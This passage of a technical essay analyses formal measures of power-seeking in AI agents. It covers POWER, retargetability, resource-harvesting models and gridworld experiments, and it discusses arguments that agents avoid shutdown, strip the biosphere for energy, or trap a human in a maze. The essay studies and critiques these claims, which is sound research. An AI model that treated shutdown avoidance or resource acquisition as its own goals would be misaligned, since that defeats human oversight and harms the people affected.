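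Turner and colleagues give an example with the same structure and numbers, in which a detour leads to a state with more POWER. They attribute the mismatch to the share of goals for which an action is optimal behaving like a median, whereas POWER is a mean. For the two thirds of goals that favor a college career, trade school is only a delay, which loses almost nothing when γ is near 1. For the third that favor the trade, the average gain is 0.25. Averaged over all goals, that gain is 0.083, the whole difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

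Unequal stakes can also make a resource look good on average when it is useless for nearly every task. In the GPU example, suppose nine out of ten jobs are short scripts and one is a long training run. An agent that always requests the larger machine gains 15.3 once and loses 0.9 nine times, for an average of 0.72. This is better than never requesting it, even though requesting is the wrong choice for 90% of the jobs. The average access value is higher, at 1.53, because the agent can skip the nine requests that would each lose 0.9. The median access value is 0.

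So a single figure for what a resource is worth doesn't show how the gains are spread across goals, which matters for interpreting an agent's behaviour. If the average gain is high but only a small share of goals benefit, most agents in that environment would be right to leave the resource alone. Almost any competent agent would take a resource that gives a small gain for nearly every goal, but it would lose little by not doing so. An experimenter who has set one known task needs only the access value for that task.

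### Resources that an agent can spend

Unlike a key, money, energy and compute are used up as an agent uses them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model such resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions or leaves part unused. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and these actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region and depends only on the final state of the universe.

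Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what such an agent does in a region whose state doesn't affect its utility. They call an action null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for the region that may use resources temporarily, but returns all of them and at some point produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources from elsewhere.

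They prove three theorems about this:

- If a cheap lunch in that region needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle or had already assigned there, then at least one optimal plan includes a productive action in the region.
- If the resources from the region make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan includes such an action.
- The conclusion still holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

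The first result shows only that harvesting does no harm, so an agent with no use for the resources may be indifferent to taking them. The second requires the resources to be useful. The third comes close to measuring what the resources are worth. The improvement elsewhere serves as an access value, and the agent harvests when this value exceeds the most it could lose by disturbing the region.

Their toy example, the Bit Universe, is small enough that we can count the possible outcomes. Each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region of four bits, all 0, starts with no energy, and does not value a neighbouring region.

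| Bits it may burn in the neighbouring region | Most 1s it can make | Gain from the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Without the neighbouring region, the agent has to burn two of its own bits to flip the other two. Four bits from next door let it keep all of its own, so access to them is worth 2. The value of each bit depends on how many others the agent gets. The first is worth nothing without a second, because one extra unit of energy leaves the agent with an odd bit it can't use. A fifth is also worth nothing, because no 0s remain to flip. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If the agent doesn't care about one region, and the other regions hold at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

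They conclude from the model that powerful agents will strip any region that yields a net gain, unless their goals give them a reason not to, and will trade with others only as long as trade brings in more than taking. They argue that anyone who expects a powerful AI system to leave the Earth alone because there is more energy elsewhere would have to show that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

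Much of this depends on how the model treats time. The agent acts in every region at every step, so work in one region never takes attention away from another, and because only the final state counts, delay doesn't affect the result. In the key example, fetching was the wrong choice for many goals because it delayed the agent by one step. The figure for sunlight also measures only the energy available. It doesn't account for the time and effort needed to collect that energy, or what the agent could have done with them instead.

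Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent is practically omniscient, and they write that the model is not suited to finding the conditions under which a real, limited system would start to behave this way. The agent also stands outside its universe, so computing resources have to be modeled indirectly, for example by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it has acquired them. An experimenter who wants to measure the value of compute to an agent that runs on it faces the same difficulty, and has to specify in the model how much faster or better the agent works with more compute.

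## Which goals to average over, and what holds for most of them

In the three-state GPU model, requesting the larger machine seeks more POWER under the three hand-written goals and less under independent uniform rewards. The environment doesn't determine which goal distribution is right, so anyone who reports a POWER figure has to defend a choice of goals. Turner and colleagues try to avoid this by looking for statements that hold for most goals, whichever distribution one starts from. They succeed in part, but much of the same choice has to be made when deciding how to describe the states.

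### Reassigning the rewards

A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by reassigning its rewards to states in every possible way. If a function gives a reward of 1 to one state and 0 to all the others, its orbit has one member for each state, because the 1 could go to any of them. A goal distribution also has an orbit, whose members keep the same probabilities but attach the rewards to different states.

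Turner and colleagues then say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the first state strictly more POWER than the second as give it strictly less.

The states *shuttle* and *open*, each with its one neighbour, illustrate the count. Suppose the four states have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are 24 possible orders, and γ is 0.9.

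- In 12 of the orders, the 3 is in *open* or its neighbour. An agent in *open* can collect 3 on every step, so *open* has more POWER.
- In 6 of them, the 3 is in *shuttle* itself, which then has more POWER.
- In the remaining 6, the 3 is in *shuttle*'s neighbour. An agent in *shuttle* goes back and forth and gets (3 + 0.9x)/1.9 per step, where x is the reward in *shuttle*. This is 1.58, 2.05 or 2.53 when x is 0, 1 or 2. An agent in *open* gets 2, 2 or 1 in the same cases, so *shuttle* has more POWER in four of the six orders and *open* in two.

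*Open* comes out ahead in 14 orders and *shuttle* in 10.

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues gives the direction of this result without counting. An agent in *shuttle* can stay there or go back and forth. An agent in *open* can do either, and can also move to the neighbour and stay there. If we swap the names of *shuttle* and *open*, and of their neighbours, every visit distribution available from *shuttle* becomes one available from *open*, so the list for *open* contains a copy of the list for *shuttle*. Turner and colleagues prove that a state whose list contains a copy of another state's list has at least as much POWER as that state for most distributions, at every γ. The copy may leave out dominated visit distributions.

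The proof pairs up distributions over goals. For each distribution that gives *shuttle* more POWER than *open*, it swaps the rewards in the same way as the names. *Open* now has the rewards that *shuttle* had, along with every option that *shuttle* offered, so its POWER is at least what *shuttle*'s was. *Shuttle* has *open*'s old rewards but one option fewer, so its POWER is at most what *open*'s was. Since *shuttle* was ahead before the swap, *open* is ahead after it. Repeating the swap restores the original distribution, so no two distributions that favour *shuttle* can turn into the same one, and at least as many distributions favour *open* as favour *shuttle*. In the example, the 10 orders that favour *shuttle* pair off with 10 of the 14 that favour *open*. In the other 4, *open* is ahead both before and after the swap.

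"Most" here means at least half of an orbit. If one of the four rewards is 1 and the rest are 0, *open* has more POWER for two members of the orbit and *shuttle* has more for the other two, and the proposition still holds. The proposition also compares only two states at a time. At least half of an orbit may rank *dead end* no higher than *shuttle*, and at least half may rank *shuttle* no higher than *open*, but these may be different members, so it doesn't follow that most distributions put all three states in that order.

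When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and the ordering holds for the distribution itself rather than only for most of its orbit. This is why *dead end*, *shuttle* and *open* kept the same order at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

### Where agents end up

Proposition 6.6 applies only when two parts of an environment match step for step, and few environments are that regular. Theorem 6.13 has a weaker condition because it sets γ to 1, so only the long-run average reward counts. The only relevant feature of a policy is then the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, for example by staying in one room forever or going round a fixed loop. Suppose one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any state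 with the remaining outcomes that could be best for some goal. For most distributions over goals, an optimal policy is then at least as likely to lead to the set that contains the copy as to the other.

Suppose the hub in the key example had three locked rooms and two open ones. The set of locked rooms would contain a copy of the set of open rooms, so for most goal distributions a perfectly patient agent would be at least as likely to end up behind a locked door. Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. The player can never leave the "game over" state, but a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most reward functions it is optimal at γ = 1 to avoid running straight into a ghost, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's score.

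The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, not its first move, so it doesn't settle whether a detour such as trade school is the better choice.

### An ordering without a size

A designer can apply these results to a diagram of a sandbox before running any planning algorithm. Suppose an agent can either delete a set of files or archive them. If it deletes them, it can only carry on without them. If it archives them, it can carry on without them in the same way or restore them. Archiving therefore leads to at least as much POWER as deleting for most goal distributions, and the designer can establish this without writing down a reward function.

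However, Proposition 6.6 does not give the size of the difference in POWER. With independent uniform rewards, a second room to settle in adds 0.167 to an agent's POWER and a hundredth room adds only 0.0001, but the proposition's conclusion is the same in both cases. An experimenter who wants to know whether the extra room was worth three steps of an agent's time has to compute the difference.

Many comparisons also fall outside the theorems. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make the conditions hard to satisfy. Even without chance, the original key example at γ = 0.9 doesn't meet them. An agent that fetches the key reaches its room one step later than an agent that goes straight there, and renaming states can't remove that step. Proposition 6.6 therefore can't show whether fetching the key is a good idea, though access value could.

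### Agents that are not optimal

Both theorems are about optimal policies, which trained agents rarely follow in a complicated environment. Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not need optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes the procedure choose A can be rearranged to make it choose B.

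Turner and Tadepalli's simplest case is a Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. The agent assigns these endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the highest. Of the six possible orders, two give the 10 to death and four give it to a fruit. Any order that leads to death can be turned into one that leads to a fruit in two ways, by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any two sets of outcomes, A and B. If n such rearrangements turn settings that lead to A into settings that lead to B, and the results are always different and admissible, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. Turner and colleagues had left open whether more symmetries make the tendency stronger. The theorem shows that they do when strength is measured by the number of goals, but it does not measure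 how much the agent gains under any of those goals.

The agent does not have to maximise anything. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies, as does one that chooses death when a number from 1 to 6 is 1 and a fruit otherwise. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its setting, does not qualify.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The player starts with five actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If an agent takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to take one of the other actions as lead it to climb down. They find the same ratio for a simple learner that tries the actions and then settles on the best one.

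For longer stretches of play, Turner and Tadepalli base the reward on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect agent leaves the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the room, so rewards placed outside it cannot change what DQN learns. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because they can find more of the outcomes an environment allows.

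The answer also depends on whether the shuffled rewards are assigned to first actions or to later situations. Suppose the player will die at once unless it goes down the ladder. Most reward functions on first actions still favour one of the other four actions, while most reward functions on later situations favour going down, because a dead player can't reach many of those situations. An experimenter has to decide which kind of goal is relevant before interpreting either count.

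### Splitting a state into copies

Both theorems count ways of assigning rewards to states, and the number of states depends on how the modeler defines them. Suppose a job can finish either on the agent's own node (one machine in a cluster) or on a node that belongs to the elevated account. If the two outcomes have independent uniform rewards, each is better for half of the goals. Now suppose the elevated account has nine identical nodes and the model records which one the agent chooses. The job runs exactly as before, but there are now ten outcomes, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the elevated account is best for nine goals in ten. POWER also rises, from 1/2 to 9/10, for an agent that has already committed itself to the elevated account, because it now gets the best of nine random rewards instead of a single one.

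The same thing happens to the price of a resource. In the original key example, with two open and two locked rooms, let γ be close to 1 so that the delay no longer matters. Suppose also that each room has a light, which the agent can leave on or off for good. Whether the model includes the light makes a large difference:

| Where the model records the light | Average reward per step, key barred | Average reward per step, key allowed | Access value of the key | Goals for which the best outcome is behind a locked door |
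|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.133 | 1/2 |
| Locked rooms only | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.190 | 2/3 |
| Open rooms only | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.057 | 1/3 |
| All rooms | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.089 | 1/2 |

Even when the model treats all the rooms alike, recording the light lowers the access value of the key by a third, because the agent has more to choose from without the key. This matters for software sandboxes, where the full state includes log entries, timestamps and process numbers that no sensible task depends on.

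Thorstad objects by imagining an environment in which an agent can avoid shutdown by entering a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. He calls the network Dreamland and suggests that the agent might spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning of Turner and colleagues implies that entering it is optimal for most goals. If one accepts this, the threat of agents that resist shutdown has an easy technical fix. Alternatively, one could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

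His dilemma weakens the theorems as forecasts and also affects POWER as a measure, since the figures in the table change for the same reason. A forecaster has to know which differences between states an unknown agent will care about, but someone measuring a sandbox can decide which differences matter for the tasks under study and give equal rewards to states that differ only in other ways.

### Four candidate distributions

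**Independent uniform rewards** are the easiest to work with, and they treat every state alike. They are reasonable for a small gridworld where each square is a plausible place to want to be. In a sandbox full of files, nearly all such goals would be about meaningless combinations of details, and the results would mainly reflect how finely the model distinguishes states.

A second possibility is to put **rewards on features** of a state instead of on the state itself. For Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli assign a weight to each of four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) and add up the weights of the items the player holds. Two screens with the same items then have the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. In the key example, rewards that depended only on the room would make the first row of the table correct whether or not the model recorded the light.

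Choosing the goals now means choosing features and weights. In the GPU model, the only feature might be the amount of work done per step, with the same values as the rewards of the long training run. If the weight on work is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the larger machine has an average access value of 7.65 at γ = 0.9. If it is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average is about 3.8, because half of the goals penalise work and the machine is of no use for them. Hardly any user of a computing cluster wants less work done, so the symmetric range is unrealistic, even though it looks neutral.

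For most sandboxes, **a sample of real tasks** is probably the most useful distribution. The experimenter lists the jobs that agents are likely to get and weights each by how often it comes up. If the three GPU jobs are equally common, the larger machine's average access value is 7.8. If 16 jobs in 20 are short scripts, three are long training runs and one is too big for the small machine, the average is 2.7. Each figure is correct for its mix, and a reader who knows the mix can tell whether it resembles the one they care about.

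Different tasks also need a common unit of reward, and the choice of unit can change which task the larger machine matters more for. In raw reward, the machine is worth 15.3 for the long training run and 8.1 for the oversized job. If we divide each task's rewards by the best total obtainable for that task, the figures are 0.60 and 1, because the oversized job achieves nothing without the machine. No theorem settles which scale is right. It depends on whether the experimenter is interested in total output or in the share of each task that gets done.

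*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines **training-compatible goals** as the reward functions under which all of the agent's actions in training are optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which agents learn to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

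Krakovna and Kramar suppose that an agent has learned one of these goals at random and faces a new situation from which it can't return to any training state. One of its actions shuts it down. Swapping rewards among the new states doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, so all the resulting goals are still compatible with that behaviour. If shutdown is optimal under one goal, it becomes optimal to avoid shutdown when the shutdown state's reward is swapped with that of any state the agent could reach and revisit, with an expected discounted number of visits above 1. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the goals.

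The condition is easy to meet when γ is high. If an agent can reach a state in d steps and then stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is above 1 for any state up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 for any state up to 459 steps away.

Two features of the model favor the result. First, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects a terminal state's reward forever. Second, n counts states, so splitting states raises it. If nine states qualify, the proportion is 90%. Adding a detail with ten possible values to the description of each state turns the nine into 90 and raises the proportion to almost 99%. Krakovna and Kramar list further assumptions they would like to see relaxed, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that it acquires this goal at random from the compatible set, and that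 rewards are never negative.

An experimenter can use their idea without these assumptions. If training fixes the agent's goals in familiar situations, it makes sense to hold the rewards there constant and vary only the rewards elsewhere.

### Forecasting behaviour and measuring an environment

Researchers can use POWER to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, or to measure what a known environment offers for specified goals. Nearly all the published objections are about prediction, and only some of them also apply to measurement.

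One of Thorstad's objections applies only to prediction. He argues that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards, because it acts on the values it has. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements would favour a crime, yet he would be no more likely to commit one. By the same reasoning, an agent may be shutdown-seeking because of how people trained it rather than by luck.

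Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that counting every member of an orbit equally does not make each one equally likely, and that designers try to specify good reward functions, though a good one may be hard to find. The work on training-compatible goals is a more direct reply, since it keeps only the goals that fit what the agent did in training. But it then draws from those goals at random, which is the step Thorstad doubts. He seems right that a count of goals is weak evidence about any particular agent. This does not affect the calculation of what an elevated account is worth for a given training job, because that calculation does not require the job to be a random draw.

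Thorstad also objects that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. Arguments for catastrophic risk need agents that will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, whereas Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. High POWER means that an agent is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save the whales or drink green tea. This is a fair objection to the strong thesis, but how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals is what someone measuring a sandbox wants to know.

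Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, but he does not find a general bias towards acquiring resources. Thorstad concludes that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about the agents. Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, since the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up is bound to be useful. POWER comes close to this, because it is built from optimal value. That would be a serious fault in an argument that agents will seek power, but it is much less serious in a measure, since the experimenter wants to learn how much better off the agent would be and whether that gain exceeds what the agent gives up to get there.

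Tarsney's main objection matters for both uses. Tarsney assumes only that an agent's utilities are as likely to be arranged one way as any other, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. These assumptions support some comparisons. If one position lets an agent bring about everything it could from another, and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents are more likely to choose.

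His proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agent. With ten possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- In *avoid*, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- In *favour*, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for all the others, gets 1 from *avoid* and 0.92 from *favour*. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for all the others, gets 0.11 from *avoid* and 0.25 from *favour*. Both patterns treat the ten outcomes symmetrically, so symmetry doesn't determine which position gives more power.

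Someone who has chosen a distribution can still compare the two. With independent uniform utilities, the average is about 0.545 for *avoid* and 0.568 for *favour*. Tarsney notes that assuming a distribution makes quantitative claims possible. In practice, an experimenter should check whether a ranking changes between easy and hard goals. Keeping a server from crashing is an easy goal, because almost any outcome other than a crash will do. Winning a contest where only the top score counts is a hard one. If extra compute helps with both, the experimenter can be fairly confident that it is useful, but if it helps with only one, a single average would hide the difference.

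Tarsney thinks forecasts based on power are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Gaining such power would be worthwhile for nearly any goal, unless the agent's prospects were already excellent or getting it meant giving up a great deal. He expects power to predict much less when many agents compete and none has a realistic chance of gaining that much.

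Turner himself has doubts about the focus on optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli caution that trained systems may not be best understood as optimising the reward function used to train them, because reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward afterwards. A critic had called the study of optimal policies misguided because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation. Turner defended the approach at first, but later wrote that the critic had been right. He still considers the power-seeking theorems interesting, but as claims about goals that a system represents internally and plans with, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

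This reservation also limits measurement, but only in large environments. Nobody can compute the optimal value of a sandbox with a file system and an internet connection, and we can't expect any agent to reach it. In a gridworld with a few thousand states, an ordinary computer can find the optimal policy exactly, so an experimenter can calculate POWER instead of reasoning about what holds for most goals.

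## Computing POWER in gridworlds, for one agent and for two

Calculating POWER directly from its definition requires listing the visit distributions available from each state and averaging the largest dot product over the goals, but the list soon becomes unmanageable. On a 3×3 grid where an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring cell, it has 103,680 policies, and in a maze of 31 cells it has more than two billion. A program can avoid the list by picking goals at random, finding the best achievable value for each, and averaging the results.

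### The calculation step by step

The program needs a table of where each action leads from each state, a discount factor and a goal distribution. It then works as follows:

1. It draws a reward function. With independent uniform rewards, this means picking a random number between 0 and 1 for every state.
2. It finds the optimal value of every state for those rewards by value iteration. All values start at 0. The program goes through the states and replaces each value with the state's own reward plus γ times the highest value the agent can move to from there. One pass through all the states is a sweep, and the program repeats the sweeps until the values barely change.
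3. It subtracts each state's own reward from its value and multiplies the result by (1−γ)/γ.
4. It goes back to the first step with a new reward function, and after many rounds it averages the results for each state.

The calculation for the state called *shuttle* earlier is short enough to do by hand. From there, the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. With γ = 0.9, suppose the program draws a reward of 0.2 for *shuttle* and 0.8 for the neighbour, so that going back and forth is better than staying. After the first sweep, the values are 0.2 and 0.8. In the second, *shuttle* gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92 and the neighbour gets 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98. The third gives about 1.08 and 1.63, and the values converge to 4.84 and 5.16. Subtracting 0.2 from 4.84 and dividing by 9 gives 0.516, which is this goal's contribution to the POWER of *shuttle*.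 Over many goals, the average approaches the 0.588 calculated earlier. States with a known answer are useful for checking the program, because a mistake in the normalisation shows up at once.

Each round produces a result for every state, so a single run gives a map of POWER over the whole environment.

### Sweeps, draws and sampling error

In a world without chance events, the number of elementary steps is draws × sweeps × states × actions. If an action can lead to several states, each step takes longer because the program must average over those states.

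The number of sweeps needed depends on γ, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100, so starting from 0 the error after k sweeps is at most 100 × 0.99^k. This falls below 0.01 after 917 sweeps. At γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps are enough. POWER needs fewer sweeps than the values do at γ = 0.99, because its normalisation divides every error by 99, and 460 sweeps bring its error below 0.01.

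For a maze of 31 cells with at most five actions in each, 10,000 draws of 917 sweeps each take about 1.4 billion steps. An ordinary laptop can do that in minutes at most.

The other source of error is the random choice of goals. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of goals drawn. In *open*, where an agent takes the better of two cells, the result for one goal typically differs from the average over all goals by about 0.24. An average over 100 goals is therefore typically off by about 0.024, and an average over 10,000 goals by about 0.0024.

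To measure a resource's effect on POWER, an experimenter subtracts one estimated average from another, and the difference may be smaller than the error in either. Using the same sampled reward functions in both runs reduces this problem. If each run draws its own, one may happen to get higher rewards for the rooms, and that luck will look like an effect of the resource. With shared draws, the luck affects both runs and mostly cancels out.

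In the key example, the holding value of the key was only about 0.012. Estimating it with a typical error of 0.001 takes about 800 reward functions if both runs share them and about 51,000 per run if they don't. Sharing only works if a room has the same reward whether or not the agent holds the key. If a program gave "third room with the key" and "third room without the key" separate random rewards, the rewards in the two runs would no longer match. The agent would also have extra sources of reward, as it did when the lights were recorded.

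### Where POWER lies in a maze

In October 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published calculations of POWER in gridworlds in a sequence of posts called *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. Harris wanted to know whether AI systems that learn faster than humans would compete with humans by default. The first post covered the single-agent case as groundwork. Harris used independent uniform rewards and solved each reward function by value iteration.

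On the 3×3 grid, the agent has the most POWER in the centre and the least in the corners. From the centre it can stay or step in four directions, and every cell is within two steps. From a corner it can stay or step in two directions, and the opposite corner is four steps away.

The maze has 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. On the small grid, the cells with the most available moves are also the most central, but in the maze these properties can differ. At one junction near the edge, the agent can stay or move in three directions, but the farthest cell is at least 10 steps away. Another junction near the centre offers the same number of moves, and no cell is more than 7 steps away.

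At γ = 0.01 the two junctions have about the same POWER as each other, and the same is true among the corridor cells and among the dead ends. This is because an agent that can choose among n cells has a POWER of n/(n+1) when only the next step matters. A dead end offers two cells, including the one the agent is in, so its POWER is about 2/3. A corridor cell offers three and has a POWER of about 3/4, and a three-way junction offers four and has about 4/5.

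As γ rises towards 0.99, the high POWER values shift from the outlying junctions to a few cells in the middle of the maze. An agent that plans far ahead will eventually reach its favourite cell, so starting points differ in how long the trip takes. Harris found the same shift on an irregular 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face.

Both the level of POWER and its distribution across cells change with γ. An agent that can always stay put never loses POWER as γ rises, because it can walk to a better cell and remain there, and a larger γ gives more weight to the time after it arrives. In other environments POWER can fall, as it did for *shuttle*. The colours on Harris's maps show only how cells rank at one value of γ, so a cell in a duller colour at γ = 0.99 may still have more POWER than it had at γ = 0.01.

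The ranking of positions changes with γ, so anyone estimating the value of a resource has to match γ to the length of the task, as in the earlier example of the distant key.

### A human who learns first and an AI that learns second

POWER is harder to define for two agents because it uses the optimal value, and what is optimal for one agent depends on what the other does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own policy. But there can be several equilibria with different values, so defining POWER this way would not give it a single value.

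Harris avoids this by letting the agents learn one after the other. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI, and the AI learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still. For each pair of reward functions, the procedure has four steps:

1. The AI moves at random, and the human finds the best policy for its own goal in that environment. This represents a human alone in nature, before anyone has built a capable AI.
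2. The human's policy is then frozen.
3. The AI finds the best policy for its own goal against the frozen human policy.
4. The program evaluates both policies together and gives each agent the value it actually obtains from each state.

Averaging over many pairs of goals gives each state two POWERs, one for the human and one for the AI. The AI's POWER is still an optimal value, given how the human behaves. The human's POWER is not optimal, because it measures how well the human does alongside a capable AI while following a policy learned before the AI became capable.

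As in the one-agent case, the formula for the human's POWER subtracts a reward from the value of the human's policy and normalises the result. The main text of the posts subtracts the AI's reward, which must be a misprint. The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, so the reward has to be the human's own, as it is in the sequence's technical appendix. The mistake would not have changed the averages in these experiments, because both agents' rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so either subtraction removes 1/2 on average. It would produce wrong figures if the two agents' goal distributions had different averages.

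### Identical goals and unrelated goals

The first test with two agents used the 3×3 grid. The agents could pass through each other and occupy the same cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

When both agents always have the same reward function, their POWERs are identical in every state, because they move at the same time and receive the same rewards. Surprisingly, the human's POWER is higher when the human is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.9206) than when the positions are reversed (0.9139). The human learned its policy when the AI was moving at random, while the AI has planned around what the human will do, so the centre's extra room to move is more useful when the AI has it.

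When the two reward functions are independent, the human's POWER is highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and it falls as the AI gets more options. The AI's POWER depends on its own position and barely on the human's. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two POWERs is about −0.5. Harris uses the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for this tendency of two agents with unrelated goals to value opposite positions.

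The result is odd, since neither agent can get in the other's way on this grid. It occurs because the program draws a separate reward for every joint state (pair of positions), so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither agent's position could affect the other's POWER, and the correlation would be zero.

A much smaller case shows how the loss arises. Suppose only the next step matters and the human can go to either of two cells. If the AI has one possible move, the human picks the better of two rewards and gets 2/3 on average. If the AI has two possible moves, each of the human's cells has two possible rewards, one for each place the AI may go. The human learned while the AI was moving at random, so it picks the cell with the better average and gets about 0.617. The AI knows which cell the human will choose and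 takes the better of its own two rewards, so it gets 2/3 on average, however many cells the human can choose from.

In this small case, the human loses because the AI's moves change what the human gets in ways the human cannot foresee, not because the two compete over a scarce good. Many real situations are like this, since people care what others do to a shared world. In a sandbox where two agents work on separate files, however, drawing rewards over joint states would be hard to justify, and the negative correlation would mostly reflect that choice.

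Harris also measured how similar the agents' goals must be before the correlation between their POWERs stops being negative. The program gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent ones otherwise, so this probability was also the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between their POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. This threshold depends on how the goals were mixed, and correlation is a crude measure of agreement. Harris points out that the AI's highest rewards could lie exactly where the human's are lowest even if the overall correlation was high. An AI that optimises would then head to the place that is worst for the human.

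### Agents that can block each other

In *Instrumental convergence*, the third post in the sequence, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022; the second name is a forum username) move the two agents into the 31-cell maze and keep their goals independent throughout. If both agents can occupy any cell, there are 961 joint states. The post then adds a rule that they can't share a cell, which leaves 930.

For short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the rule matters mainly when they are next to each other. The post compares two states with the human in the same place. In one, the AI is in a corridor cell beside the human, and in the other it is at a junction, where it has more moves. Without the rule, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at the junction. With the rule, the AI in the corridor blocks one of the human's moves, and the figures fall to 0.640 and 0.651. Being neighbours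 now hurts both agents, which gives them a shared reason to keep apart and makes the correlation between their POWERs less negative.

At γ = 0.99, the rule has the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI that reaches the mouth of this corridor in time can trap the human inside. The human's POWER is low in the cells where this could happen, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in those cells.

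| Discount factor | Correlation of the two POWERs when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and simonsdsuo saw signs of the blocking option appear fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor γ above about 0.9. Below that, being able to trap the human gave the AI no visible advantage. A position's worth therefore may not change smoothly with the discount factor, and computing it at one γ may not show what it is at others.

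The correlations measure how consistently one agent's good positions are bad for the other, but not how much either agent stands to lose. Without the rule, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowered the human's POWER by only 0.027. A correlation of −0.54 would be unchanged if all the differences were ten times as large.

### The worth of a resource when others can use it

The single-agent calculation assigns one value to a resource. With a second agent, that value also depends on whether the second agent can use the resource, and for what purpose.

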